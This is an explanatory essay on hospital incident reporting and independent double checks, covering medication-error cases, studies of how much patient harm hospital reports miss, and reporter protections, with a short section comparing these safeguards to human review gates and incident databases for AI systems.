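# Hospital incident reporting, independent double checks and the design of AI oversight

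## Two hospital safeguards and their counterparts in AI

Hospitals use two safeguards against human error. Staff report things that went wrong or nearly did, and for risky work a second person checks what the first has done before it reaches the patient. Both practices are decades old and have been studied at length. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have adopted close counterparts, in which a person approves an AI system's writing or proposed actions, and people who learn of an AI failure record it in a database. Neither hospital safeguard does as much as its designers hoped, so the hospital evidence is worth reading before anyone relies heavily on the AI versions.

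### One dose, from order to bedside

Suppose a 20 kg child needs morphine after an operation. Morphine is an opioid that relieves pain, but too much of it makes a patient drowsy, then slows their breathing and can stop it. Hospitals class morphine, like insulin, as a high-alert medication, which means that mistakes with it carry a heightened risk of serious harm.

*Opioid Infusion*, a guideline that the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne wrote for its own wards, gives a usual starting dose of 10 micrograms of morphine per kilogram of body weight per hour and a maximum of 40. For this 20 kg child, the starting dose is 200 micrograms an hour. A pump delivers the drug slowly from a 50 mL syringe. For children between 10 and 40 kg, the syringe contains 10 mg of morphine, or 200 micrograms per millilitre, so this child's pump should start at 1 mL an hour. A heavier child, or one who cannot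 have much fluid, gets 50 mg in the same volume.

The first chance for error comes when the doctor writes the order, because every later step depends on the child's weight and a simple calculation. *Weighty Mistake*, a case commentary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a 17-month-old whose electronic record listed a weight of 25 kg, roughly twice the real one. If the child's mother had not noticed the error, later doses based on weight would also have been wrong, and the pharmacy would probably have used the same incorrect weight.

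Next the order goes to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist reviews it and staff send out the drug. Some pharmacies also fill the syringes. Rashed, Whittlesea and colleagues (2019), in *Standardised concentrations of morphine infusions for nurse/patient-controlled analgesia use in children*, followed a London hospital's switch to pharmacy-filled syringes in three strengths. Staff there scored each possible error, and picking up the wrong strength scored worst. London's table of weights also differs from Melbourne's. For pain relief in which a nurse triggers the extra doses, a 20 kg child in London gets the 50 mg syringe, with the pump set to match. A nurse who moved between two such hospitals would have to relearn which syringe to use.

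At the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne, two authorised people make up each syringe and sign the record. At the bedside, a nurse loads the syringe and programmes the pump, and staff check the pump's settings against the prescription. Every hour a nurse records the child's sleepiness, breathing and heart rate, and the volume given. Sleepiness is the most important of these signs, according to the hospital's *Management of the paediatric patient receiving opioids*, because it nearly always comes before the breathing slows. The ward keeps an antidote, naloxone, which the doctor must prescribe at the same time as the morphine.

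Here are four mistakes worked through with this child's numbers. The correct dose is 10 micrograms per kilogram per hour.

| Where the error enters | What happens | Dose the child gets | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | Someone enters the weight in pounds, so 20 kg becomes 44 kg | 22 | Weighing the child again, or looking at the child and doubting the number |
| The order | The doctor slips a decimal place | 100 | Repeating the sum from the weight |
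| The syringe | A nurse picks up the 50 mg syringe and runs it at 1 mL an hour | 50 | Reading the label against the table of weights |
| The pump | A nurse programmes milligrams in place of micrograms | 10,000, unless limits in the pump stop it | Reading the pump's units against the order |

ISMP Canada, a medication-safety organisation that collects incident reports, describes three real cases of the pump mistake. The wrong weight is hard for a checker to catch, because a dose of 22 lies inside the permitted range and a colleague who recalculates from the same record will get the same answer as the doctor.

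### Errors, harm and near misses

A medication administration error is a dose given in a way that departs from the order, the preparation instructions or the hospital's policy. A nurse who runs the wrong syringe has made this kind of error. The doctor's misplaced decimal point is a prescribing error. A nurse who gives the dose as he ordered it has made no administration error under this definition, no matter how large the dose is.

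A harm event is an event in which care injured someone, whether or not anybody was at fault. For example, the child could react badly to a correct dose. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview from the inspector general of the US health department, includes known side effects and complications that nobody could have prevented, as well as the results of error. A near miss is an error that could have done harm but did not, perhaps because a colleague caught it or because the child happened to tolerate the extra morphine. Some hospitals use the term only for errors that staff catch before they reach the patient.

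### The check and the report

*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) defines a double check as a procedure in which two qualified professionals, usually nurses, independently check a medicine before the patient receives it. Independence is the most important part of this definition. In an independent double check on the morphine, the second nurse would take the order and the child's weight, work out the rate of 1 mL an hour herself, read the syringe label, and only then compare her result with her colleague's.

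In a primed double check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect before she checks. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of someone who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it.

Hospitals do not agree on what the second signature covers. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust where the policy was meant to have a second clinician confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought they were signing only for the contents of the bag or syringe.

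An incident report is an account of an error, harm or near miss, filed by someone who saw it or took part in it. *Medication errors related to high-alert medications in a paediatric university hospital* (Kuitunen, Saksa and colleagues, 2023) describes the form that staff use in Helsinki. Any staff member can file a report anonymously. They select the unit, time, place and type of incident from menus, then describe in free text what happened, what contributed and how to prevent it. Usually a senior doctor and an assistant head nurse then code the report. They record whether the incident was an actual error or a near miss, how much harm followed and at what stage the error arose, and they grade the risk from I to V by combining the severity of the injury with the likelihood of a repeat.

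Of 743 Helsinki reports about high-alert drugs over three years, 469 concerned errors that had reached the patient. There were 300 errors in giving the drug and 160 in prescribing it. These counts include only what staff noticed and chose to report, so they can miss much of what happened. HHS OIG found that US hospitals failed to capture half of the harm events among Medicare patients.

A double check is meant to stop an error in the few minutes before the drug reaches the child. An incident report can't help that child. It is meant to prevent the next error, perhaps on another ward or in another city, by getting somebody to change the syringe labels or the software. When a second nurse catches a mistake, there is no record of it unless someone reports it as a near miss, so a hospital can have a check that works well and learn nothing from it.

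### A real case

One weekend in March 2020, a four-year-old girl in an English hospital needed dalteparin, a blood thinner, for a clot in her leg. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), reconstructs the events almost hour by hour. The doctor correctly calculated the dose by hand, multiplying her weight of 15.2 kg by 100 units per kilogram and rounding to 1,500 units. He then picked an adult syringe from a list in the prescribing software, which filled the dose box with 15,000 units. He meant to change the number but did not.

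A pharmacist thought the dose looked high, consulted the standard reference, noted the "15" and approved the order. A technician dispensed it. Between Friday evening and Sunday evening, nurses gave the girl five doses, each ten times the intended amount and each checked by a second nurse. Several nurses remarked on the size of the dose, and one called it "whacking". The pharmacy's approval reassured them, as did the doctor's typed comment that the order was "as per discussion with haematology". Haematologists had discussed the drug, but at the correct dose.

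A night nurse found the error in a different way. While preparing dalteparin for another patient, she noticed that the girl's box had a purple banner instead of the orange one on the ward's usual stock. After the girl vomited blood, the nurse did the calculation herself. A scan later that day showed a new bleed in the girl's brain.

In this case, the nurses compared the syringe with the order, and the two matched because the error was in the order itself. HSIB distinguishes checking that a syringe matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription suits the patient, and found that the hospital's process had never made this distinction explicit. Investigators took up the case because the checks had failed, so it cannot show how often checks fail.

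The hospital reported the overdose to a national database of serious incidents and notified HSIB. This reporting was the second safeguard, and it could protect other children even though it came too late to help the girl. HSIB later advised hospitals that use one prescribing system for adults and children to make sure that doctors do not have to edit adult doses down for children.

### How both became routine

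Double checking is the older of the two safeguards, and it spread without much evidence that it worked. Alsulami and colleagues write that nursing adopted the practice on the assumption that it would reduce medication errors. They searched for evidence and found too little to support or refute the practice. By then it was standard policy in many British children's hospitals. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 81 of 97 respondents said that their hospital required a double check for children's doses. The survey excluded controlled drugs, such as morphine, on the ground that UK law already requires a second check for them.

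The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), which first appeared in late 1999, did more than any other document to spread incident reporting. It urged American health care to treat error as a problem of systems and to collect reports on it. At least a third of US states already had some reporting scheme for serious events, and one voluntary programme for medication errors had been running for 25 years. The Institute added a national plan for mandatory reports of deaths and serious injuries, to hold hospitals to account, and separate voluntary reports, mostly of near misses, for learning. It warned that collecting reports would be useless unless someone had the money and staff to analyse them and follow up.

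Hospital incident reporting was modeled on aviation. The Institute of Medicine judged health care to be decades behind other industries in building safer systems, and traced much of modern safety thinking to the Second World War. Until then, preventing accidents had mostly meant urging individuals to be careful. Generals who kept losing aircraft and pilots on home soil began to plan for safety as seriously as they planned for combat. Hospitals looked to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was confidential and voluntary, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes a strong push within medicine to adopt it. Incident reporting multiplied in hospitals over the following years.

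### The counterparts in AI

Both safeguards now have close counterparts in AI oversight. A clerk may read a language model's draft reply to a customer before it is sent. An agent, meaning a model that can act through other software, may need a person's approval before it deletes files or pays an invoice. The point at which the system has to wait is a review gate, and the reviewer there does the second nurse's job. The reviewer usually sees the system's answer before forming one of their own, which ISMP advises against in double checks.

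Incident reporting in AI also looks similar to hospital reporting. If an engineer approves a command that deletes a customer's records, that is a harm event. The engineer, the customer or a journalist may report it to a database of AI failures so that other users of the same system can avoid a repeat. If the engineer reads the command properly and refuses it, that is a near miss, and people outside her team are unlikely to hear of it unless she writes it up.

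A company can log everything an AI system reads, writes and does, along with every approval and how many seconds the reviewer spent on it. Hospital wards have no comparable record of what nurses do. Investigators can therefore search the logs for AI errors without waiting for someone to report them, though the logs may not show what happened to people afterwards.

The other difference is that AI models can be copied. When one nurse misreads a label, the nurse on the next ward may well read it correctly. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, which all share the same flaws. One fix can reach every copy, but a second copy used as a checker will probably miss what the first one missed. The dalteparin case was similar to some extent, because any doctor who chose that syringe from that list would have found 15,000 in the dose box.

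Hospital findings may not all carry over to AI, because companies can log AI systems completely and copy them widely, which nobody can do with people. The findings about checkers probably transfer best, since people who review an AI system's work get tired, hurried and falsely reassured much as nurses do. The findings about unreported errors are harder to transfer, because a log exists whether or not anyone was afraid to report an error.

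## How much harm hospital reports miss

A hospital can't tell from its reports how much harm went unreported. To measure that, researchers need a second list of harmful events that doesn't depend on anyone having filed a report. They usually get it from record review, searching patients' files for signs of harm. They then ask the hospital which of those events it had already recorded. The share it had recorded is its capture rate.

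### Searching the files

Reading every file from start to finish takes too long, so reviewers look for triggers, which are entries that suggest something went wrong. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* gives an abnormal laboratory value and a blood transfusion as examples. On the chart of a child receiving morphine, a dose of the antidote naloxone would be a good trigger. Triggers help reviewers decide which files to read closely, but they don't prove that anything went wrong. Reviewers who use the Global Trigger Tool, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States, first identify possible cases and then decide whether each involved harm.

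The inspector general of the US health department used a modified version of this tool on a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Physicians reviewed a case if a nurse found signs of harm in the file, if the billing data listed a diagnosis that the patient did not have on arrival, or if the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. They reviewed 420 cases and found 302 harm events.

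Record reviewers make mistakes too. Those using the Global Trigger Tool agree with one another 83% to 94% of the time, according to a systematic review that the Estonian study cites. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, is 0.65. They also can't find harm that nobody wrote down. Even so, *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes that researchers widely accept record review as the "gold standard".

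### The 2025 study

The most recent national measurement is *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published by the HHS Office of Inspector General in July 2025. It started from 299 harm events that reviewers had found in the files of a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of the patients had come to harm, and better care could have prevented 43% of the harm. HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) estimated that treating the harm cost hundreds of millions of dollars for that month.

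In 2023 the inspector general's staff asked the hospitals whether any of their systems had picked up these events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals replied about 266 of them. They had captured 94 events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. Hospitals therefore captured between 35% of these events, if they missed all the unclear ones, and 51%, if they missed none. The headline figure of half missed is the reading most favourable to the hospitals. The survey asked about events nearly five years old, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

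TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the reasons events were missed. In 46% of cases, staff regarded what happened as a known complication or side effect, part of the normal course of care, rather than as harm. In another 20%, they could not separate the event from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting that kind of event was not standard practice at the hospital (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Several hospitals required reports only for events that led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A further 4% of the missed events came to light after the patient had gone home.

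Staff said their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events, or about 4% of all the harm events in the study. If every hospital had followed its own rules perfectly, the definite captures would have risen only from 35% to roughly 39%, because most of the gap comes from what hospitals have decided to count.

Narrow definitions of an incident are justified only if they help hospitals catch the worst events, and these hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm. A hospital that never records its expected complications also can't notice when they become more common. Hospitals do have reasons for narrow definitions. A surgeon who warned a patient about infection, operated carefully and then saw an infection may not think of it as an incident, and more than half of the harm in this sample was not preventable. Filling in a form for every expected side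 effect would also take up a lot of the staff's limited time.

Hospitals missed harm from surgery and other procedures more often than other kinds of harm. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events, and other hospitals missed 46%. The inspector general thought teaching hospitals might have missed more because their care is more complex.

The inspector general had enough information to determine what happened after 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to a change such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals told patients about roughly a third of the harm events.

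Hospitals must also report some events to outside authorities. A companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), checked the 94 captured events against the reporting rules of the states and the federal agency that runs Medicare. Fifteen were reportable, and hospitals had reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In one, surgery for dying intestinal tissue was five days late.

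Some of these failures were disagreements about the rules. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, but the inspector general's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Maxwell also counted "don't know" as a failure to report, so hospitals may have sent on a few more than five. On the other hand, the fifteen include only events that hospitals had captured, and hospitals could not have sent on reportable events they had missed.

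### How much has improved since 2012

In its 2012 study, the inspector general's office found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, compared with 49% in the 2025 study. The two studies counted different things, so the drop may not reflect a large improvement, though Maxwell writes that the figures suggest one.

The 2012 study counted an event as captured only if it had reached an incident reporting system. Hospitals had captured 40 of 293 events, and nurses had reported 31 of those 40. The 2025 study also counted events that appeared in any other surveillance system. Hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events through their own reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring, such as automatic alerts. Hospitals probably know about more of the harm to their patients than they did in 2008, but comparing the two studies can't show that staff report more of it.

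The 2012 study also has the better evidence on which events staff report. They had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a definite moment and usually with someone nearby, whereas an infection develops over days without anyone seeing it happen. Severity made little difference to reporting. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding caused by blood thinners, the same class of drug as the dalteparin in the English overdose case.

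The HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospital administrators why each unreported event had not been reported. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff had not considered the event reportable, most often because there was no obvious error or the harm was an expected side effect. Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. If staff had reported all of those, incident reports would have captured 38% of events instead of 14%.

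None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. The 2012 study recommended that federal agencies create one. Thirteen years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked the same agencies to agree on common definitions of harm. They accepted the recommendation, but the office still lists it as unimplemented.

### Voluntary reports alone

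Studies that count only voluntary reports find lower capture rates. Cullen, Bates and Small (1995), in *The incident reporting system does not detect adverse drug events*, looked for drug injuries at one hospital and found that staff had filed incident reports for 6% of them. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared detection methods on 795 patient records from three US hospitals. The trigger tool found 354 harm events, while voluntary reporting found four.

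Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years at a Swedish hospital. Staff had reported 6.3% of the 271 harm events that the reviewers found. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* puts the share of harm events reported at 2% to 8% in most cases. These studies cover different countries, decades and kinds of harm, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the share is below 10%. The 14% in the inspector general's 2012 study is a little higher, perhaps because that study also counted reports to specialised systems such as infection logs.

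The low rates have two possible causes. Staff may fail to notice an error, or they may notice it and not report it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), separated the two at a pair of Australian hospitals. They audited patients' records for prescribing errors and looked for evidence that staff had spotted them. Of 539 prescribing errors serious enough to risk harm, staff had noticed 118 and reported 7. The capture rate is the product of two shares:

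share noticed × share of those reported = 118/539 × 7/118 = 22% × 6% = 1.3%

Even if staff had reported every error they noticed, the reports would have captured only 22% of errors. Encouraging staff to speak up can't reveal the other 78%, because nobody knew about them. Finding those errors takes something like an audit or an effective check.

Researchers on the same project watched nurses give medicines. Clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, occurred in 27.4% of administrations, and errors that could have harmed the patient in 10.2%, according to Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. Nobody had reported any of them. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues later repeated the comparison at two Australian children's hospitals, using an audit of 7,785 patient records. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), they again concluded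 that failure to detect errors helps explain the low reporting.

### Why staff stay silent about errors they notice

Reporting an error after noticing it takes time from a busy shift and often gets no response. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. Both groups named lack of feedback most often as a barrier, with 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses agreeing that it discouraged them from reporting. In the inspector general's 2012 study, administrators suspected that staff lacked time and that they assumed a colleague would file the report.

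Doctors report less than nurses. In the South Australian survey, 89% of nurses had ever filed a report, compared with 64% of doctors, and fewer than half of the doctors knew how to find the form. AHRQ PSNet's note on the 2012 study also lists the shortage of physician reports as a likely reason for the gap. Hospitals therefore tend to learn more about errors that nurses see, such as falls and wrong doses, than about errors of diagnosis or surgical technique.

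Vrbnjak, Denieffe and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on nurses in *Barriers to reporting medication errors and near misses among nurses*. They divided the barriers into organisational ones, such as workplace culture, the reporting system and managers' behaviour, and personal ones, such as fear.

The role of fear of punishment in this silence is disputed. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), the management consultant Mark Graban argues that the 2025 findings point more to futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but changes nothing. The low rate of investigation fits his reading. But the inspector general questioned hospitals years after the events, and a hospital's official reply is unlikely to reveal that its nurses are afraid. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against fear as a cause, though it is good evidence that definitions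 matter a great deal.

### Why more reports can mean less harm

The number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × capture rate

Suppose Ward A has 40 harm events in a year and its staff report half of them, while Ward B has 100 and its staff report a tenth. Staff then file 20 reports in Ward A and 10 in Ward B. A manager who ranked the wards by reports would conclude that Ward A was twice as dangerous, although it had fewer than half as many harm events.

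Suppose Ward B gets a new head nurse who fixes some hazards and makes reporting easier. Events fall from 100 to 80, and the capture rate rises from 10% to 30%. The ward now files 24 reports instead of 10, so harm appears to have more than doubled even though it fell by a fifth.

Of the two hospitals that Westbrook and colleagues studied, the one that filed incident reports more often had the lower rate of errors at audit. They concluded that the frequency of reports does not show which hospital is safer. Similarly, in the national studies, record review found that the share of patients harmed had barely changed, from 27% in the 2012 study to 25% in the 2025 study. But the number of harm events that hospitals captured rose from 40 to 94, in samples of almost the same size.

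Reporting habits can differ greatly. *Reported medication events in a paediatric emergency research network* compared 18 children's emergency departments and found that the rate of reported medication events varied 25-fold. Some departments may well have been more dangerous than others, but it is hard to believe that one made 25 times as many errors as another. The equation applies to any reporting scheme, including the databases of AI incidents. Readers can interpret a change in the number of reports only if they have a separate estimate of the number of events or the capture rate.

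### Estimating what nobody found

Record review misses events too, so the true total is higher than the number reviewers find. Researchers can estimate it from the overlap between two lists of events. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose that reviewers find n1 = 60 harm events on a ward, that staff report n2 = 20 events, and that m = 12 events are on both lists. The reviewers found 12 of the 20 events that staff reported, or 60%. If they were equally good at finding all the other events, their 60 events are 60% of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

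N = n1 × n2 / m

The two lists together contain 60 + 20 − 12 = 68 different events, so the reviewers and the staff both missed about 32 events.

When few events match, one more match can change the estimate substantially. If only 3 events had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 400, and a fourth match would have cut it to 300. With no matches, as with the wrongly given doses that Westbrook's team observed, the formula can't produce an estimate.

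A larger problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other, which is often false in hospitals. Heavy bleeding after surgery alarms the staff, and the transfusion is recorded in the patient's file, so both methods tend to find the event. Both tend to miss a mild drug reaction that everyone mistakes for part of the illness. The table shows a worked example for a hospital with 100 events of each kind.

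| | Conspicuous events | Quiet events | All events together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewers find (n1) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Staff report (n2) | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| On both lists (m) | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Estimate, n1 × n2 / m | 100 | 100 | 136 |

The formula gives the right answer for each kind of event separately, but when it is applied to all the events at once, it gives 136 instead of the true 200. Most of the matches come from the conspicuous events, so the two lists overlap heavily and look more complete than they are. Analysts can reduce the error by estimating each kind of event separately and adding the results, provided they can tell the kinds apart and have enough matches in each.

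The estimate can also come out too high. Near misses may leave no trace in a patient's file, so if an analyst counts staff reports of them in n2, matches become rarer and the estimate rises. Both lists have to cover the same kind of event, which for record review normally means harm. Using more sources also helps. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) combined incident reports with patients' complaints and a review of the files of patients who had died in hospital.

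The same overlap probably inflates the published capture rates. In the table, staff reported 33 of the 100 events that reviewers found, an apparent capture rate of 33%, but they reported only 45 of all 200 events, or 22.5%. The inspector general's range of 35% to 51% also covers only harm that left enough evidence in the file for reviewers to find it. If hospitals are worse at capturing harm that leaves less evidence, their real capture rate is lower.

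## Protecting people who report errors

Protecting people who report errors can help only with errors that somebody has noticed. At the two Australian hospitals where researchers audited the records, staff had reported very few of the errors they noticed. If fear keeps staff from reporting, protection could therefore reveal many more errors. They may fear an angry manager, losing their job or licence, a lawsuit or, very rarely, prosecution. No single protection covers all of these, so most schemes combine several.

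### What each protection does

It is hard to punish someone for an anonymous report, but nobody can ask the reporter questions either. Danish hospitals accept anonymous reports but advise against them for this reason, as Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005) explain in *The Danish patient safety experience*. Most staff there choose to give their names. Anonymity also gives little protection on a small ward, where a report that a child got the wrong morphine syringe on Tuesday night points to the two or three nurses on duty.

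In a confidential reporting system, the people who receive a report know who wrote it but keep the name secret. This lets them follow up, for example by phoning a nurse to ask where syringes were stored. In Denmark they must also conceal the names of the other staff involved, according to Graversen (2019), a presentation on the Danish system. The person who reports an error is often not the one who made it, so a rule that protected only reporters would leave a nurse exposed when a colleague reported her.

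Immunity from discipline stops an employer or regulator from punishing someone for what they report. The Danish Patient Safety Act, which took effect in 2004, rules out disciplinary measures, action by the health regulator and criminal sanctions "as a result of such reporting". The quotation is from a translation published by the Health Foundation, a British charity. The protection covers only penalties that result from the report. If a child's parents complain about a nurse, the authorities can discipline her on the basis of the complaint, whether or not she also filed a report.

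Legal privilege keeps a report out of court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives this protection to reports that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them. The privilege does not cover the patient's chart, so a family that sues can still find out which dose the child received and who gave it. Privilege alone does not stop a manager who has read the report from punishing the person who made it.

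A hospital can also send reports to an organisation that has no power over the people who write them. American pilots report this way to NASA, the space agency, which cannot fine them or take away their licences. In Denmark, the regions own the hospitals, and they receive and analyse the reports before forwarding them, without names, to the National Board of Health. A Danish nurse therefore reports to her own employer and relies on the law to keep it from punishing her.

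### The aviation model

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that did not regulate them. NASA's part of the programme is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms.

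Anyone, including pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers, can report an actual or potential hazard to NASA. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA, the staff who read the reports are retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots. They can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to the reporter as a receipt and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people named in the report, so a report that was confidential when it arrived soon becomes anonymous.

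This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

For all other reports, the FAA makes two promises. It will not ask NASA for a report, or use one to punish anybody. And if it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a radar recording, it may still make a formal finding against the person, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate, provided that:

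- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the work;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

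The returned strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. Air traffic controllers come under a separate scheme and do not get this waiver. A pilot can report as often as she likes, but the FAA's finding against her stands even when it imposes no penalty, so under the five-year condition she can't count on a second waiver soon after the first.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the FAA will notice and suspend her for 30 days. If she stays silent, she loses six days of flying on average. If she reports, she spends a few minutes on a form and removes the risk. Lawyers for AOPA, a pilots' association, write in *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* that they recommend the form to anyone who will listen.

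Pilots who report errors to NASA can have penalties waived, which gives them a reason to report because they know that radar or a controller may have recorded what they did. A nurse who is the only person to notice her own mistake doesn't have this reason. She is unlikely to be penalized if she stays silent, so a protective policy can at best make reporting equally safe, and she still has to find the time and admit the mistake. A hospital that copied NASA's confidentiality without the waiver would leave out much of what attracts pilots. Even with a waiver, it would probably get fewer reports than aviation does.

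The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large national network of hospitals, copied the model. In 2000 it agreed with NASA to create a Patient Safety Reporting System, which let hospital staff send voluntary, confidential reports outside the department's own system. This is a useful precedent for the design, but other hospitals can't learn from it whether the design reduces harm.

### Blame-free reporting and just culture

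Blame-free reporting means that nobody can use a report as grounds for punishing anyone. In a just culture, the hospital bases its response on a person's conduct, regardless of how it learned of it. It excuses honest mistakes, coaches staff who have risky habits and punishes recklessness.

Suppose a nurse treating the 20 kg child from the earlier morphine example runs the stronger syringe at the weaker one's rate and gives five times the intended dose. She realises an hour later and files a report. Under blame-free reporting, the report can't lead to discipline, so her manager does not need to ask what she was thinking.

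Just culture judges a nurse's choices rather than the injury. If a nurse starts a child's pump with the stronger of two syringes, at a rate that is wrong for it, the child gets the same dose whatever her reason, but the manager has to find out how it happened. If the syringes were side by side with similar labels and she misread one, she made an honest mistake, and the hospital should support her and store the syringes apart. If she didn't compare the label with the table of weights because nurses on that ward usually skip this when they are busy, the manager should coach her and find out why the whole ward has the same habit. If she saw that it was the stronger syringe, knew that the rate was wrong for it and started the pump anyway because she wanted her break, she was reckless and the hospital should discipline her.

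The rules also differ if she says nothing and a colleague finds the error in the pump's log. Blame-free reporting then doesn't protect her, because she made no report. Just culture would still excuse an honest misreading, though probably not the decision to hide it. The FAA uses both rules. Its ban on using reports is blame-free, while its waiver is more like just culture because it covers only inadvertent violations.

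The fairness of a just culture depends on who decides whether an error was reckless. A manager who set the staffing level, or who knew that nurses were skipping the check, has an interest in blaming the nurse. The manager also knows the outcome, and a missed warning looks more obvious after a patient has been injured. Hospitals can reduce both problems by giving the decision to a panel that isn't told about the injury, and asking it whether colleagues with the same training would have acted as the nurse did. Blame-free reporting avoids both problems entirely, but it also protects the occasional reckless nurse who files a report.

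In a 2024 federal survey of US hospital staff, only 64% of respondents said that leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes and concentrated on learning from them, while more than 80% said that staff worked together as an effective team, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The survey covered 284,036 people at 445 hospitals. These hospitals volunteered their data and do not represent all US hospitals, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*. AHRQ scheduled its next round of data collection for June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

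Patients and their families also object that keeping reports secret and barring punishment for what is in them may leave nobody accountable for the injury. In Denmark, patients can still complain to the disciplinary authorities and claim compensation under a separate law, which Patienterstatningen's *Summary of the Danish Act on the Right to Complain* sets out. But the people who handle complaints and claims can't see the incident reports, so a patient first has to learn of the injury some other way. In the US inspector general's 2025 study, hospitals had told patients about only a third of harm events. Denmark's approach works only if hospitals tell patients about a much larger share.

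The Health Foundation contrasts the Danish law with a proposal by an English public inquiry to prosecute staff who mislead the people affected by an incident. The two approaches are compatible, because a country could protect a nurse who reports her mistake and still prosecute one who lies about it to the family. Pharmacy Times (2026) similarly argues for having both blame-free voluntary reports for learning and mandatory reports so that hospitals can't hide their failures from the public.

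### Whether protection brings in more reports

The best-known evidence comes from Edmondson (1996). *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected errors in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and of the unit itself. Edmondson had predicted that better-led units would have fewer errors. The highest rate was more than ten times the lowest, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

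Edmondson then had another researcher observe the units and interview staff, without telling him what she had found. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses told him that errors were normal and that they were not afraid to talk about them. She concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where mistakes have serious consequences.

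Her explanation is plausible, and it matches the two Australian hospitals, where the hospital with more reports had the lower error rate at audit. But eight units is a very small sample, and she did not assign managers to units, so the units with better managers may also have been better at noticing errors, or may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs.

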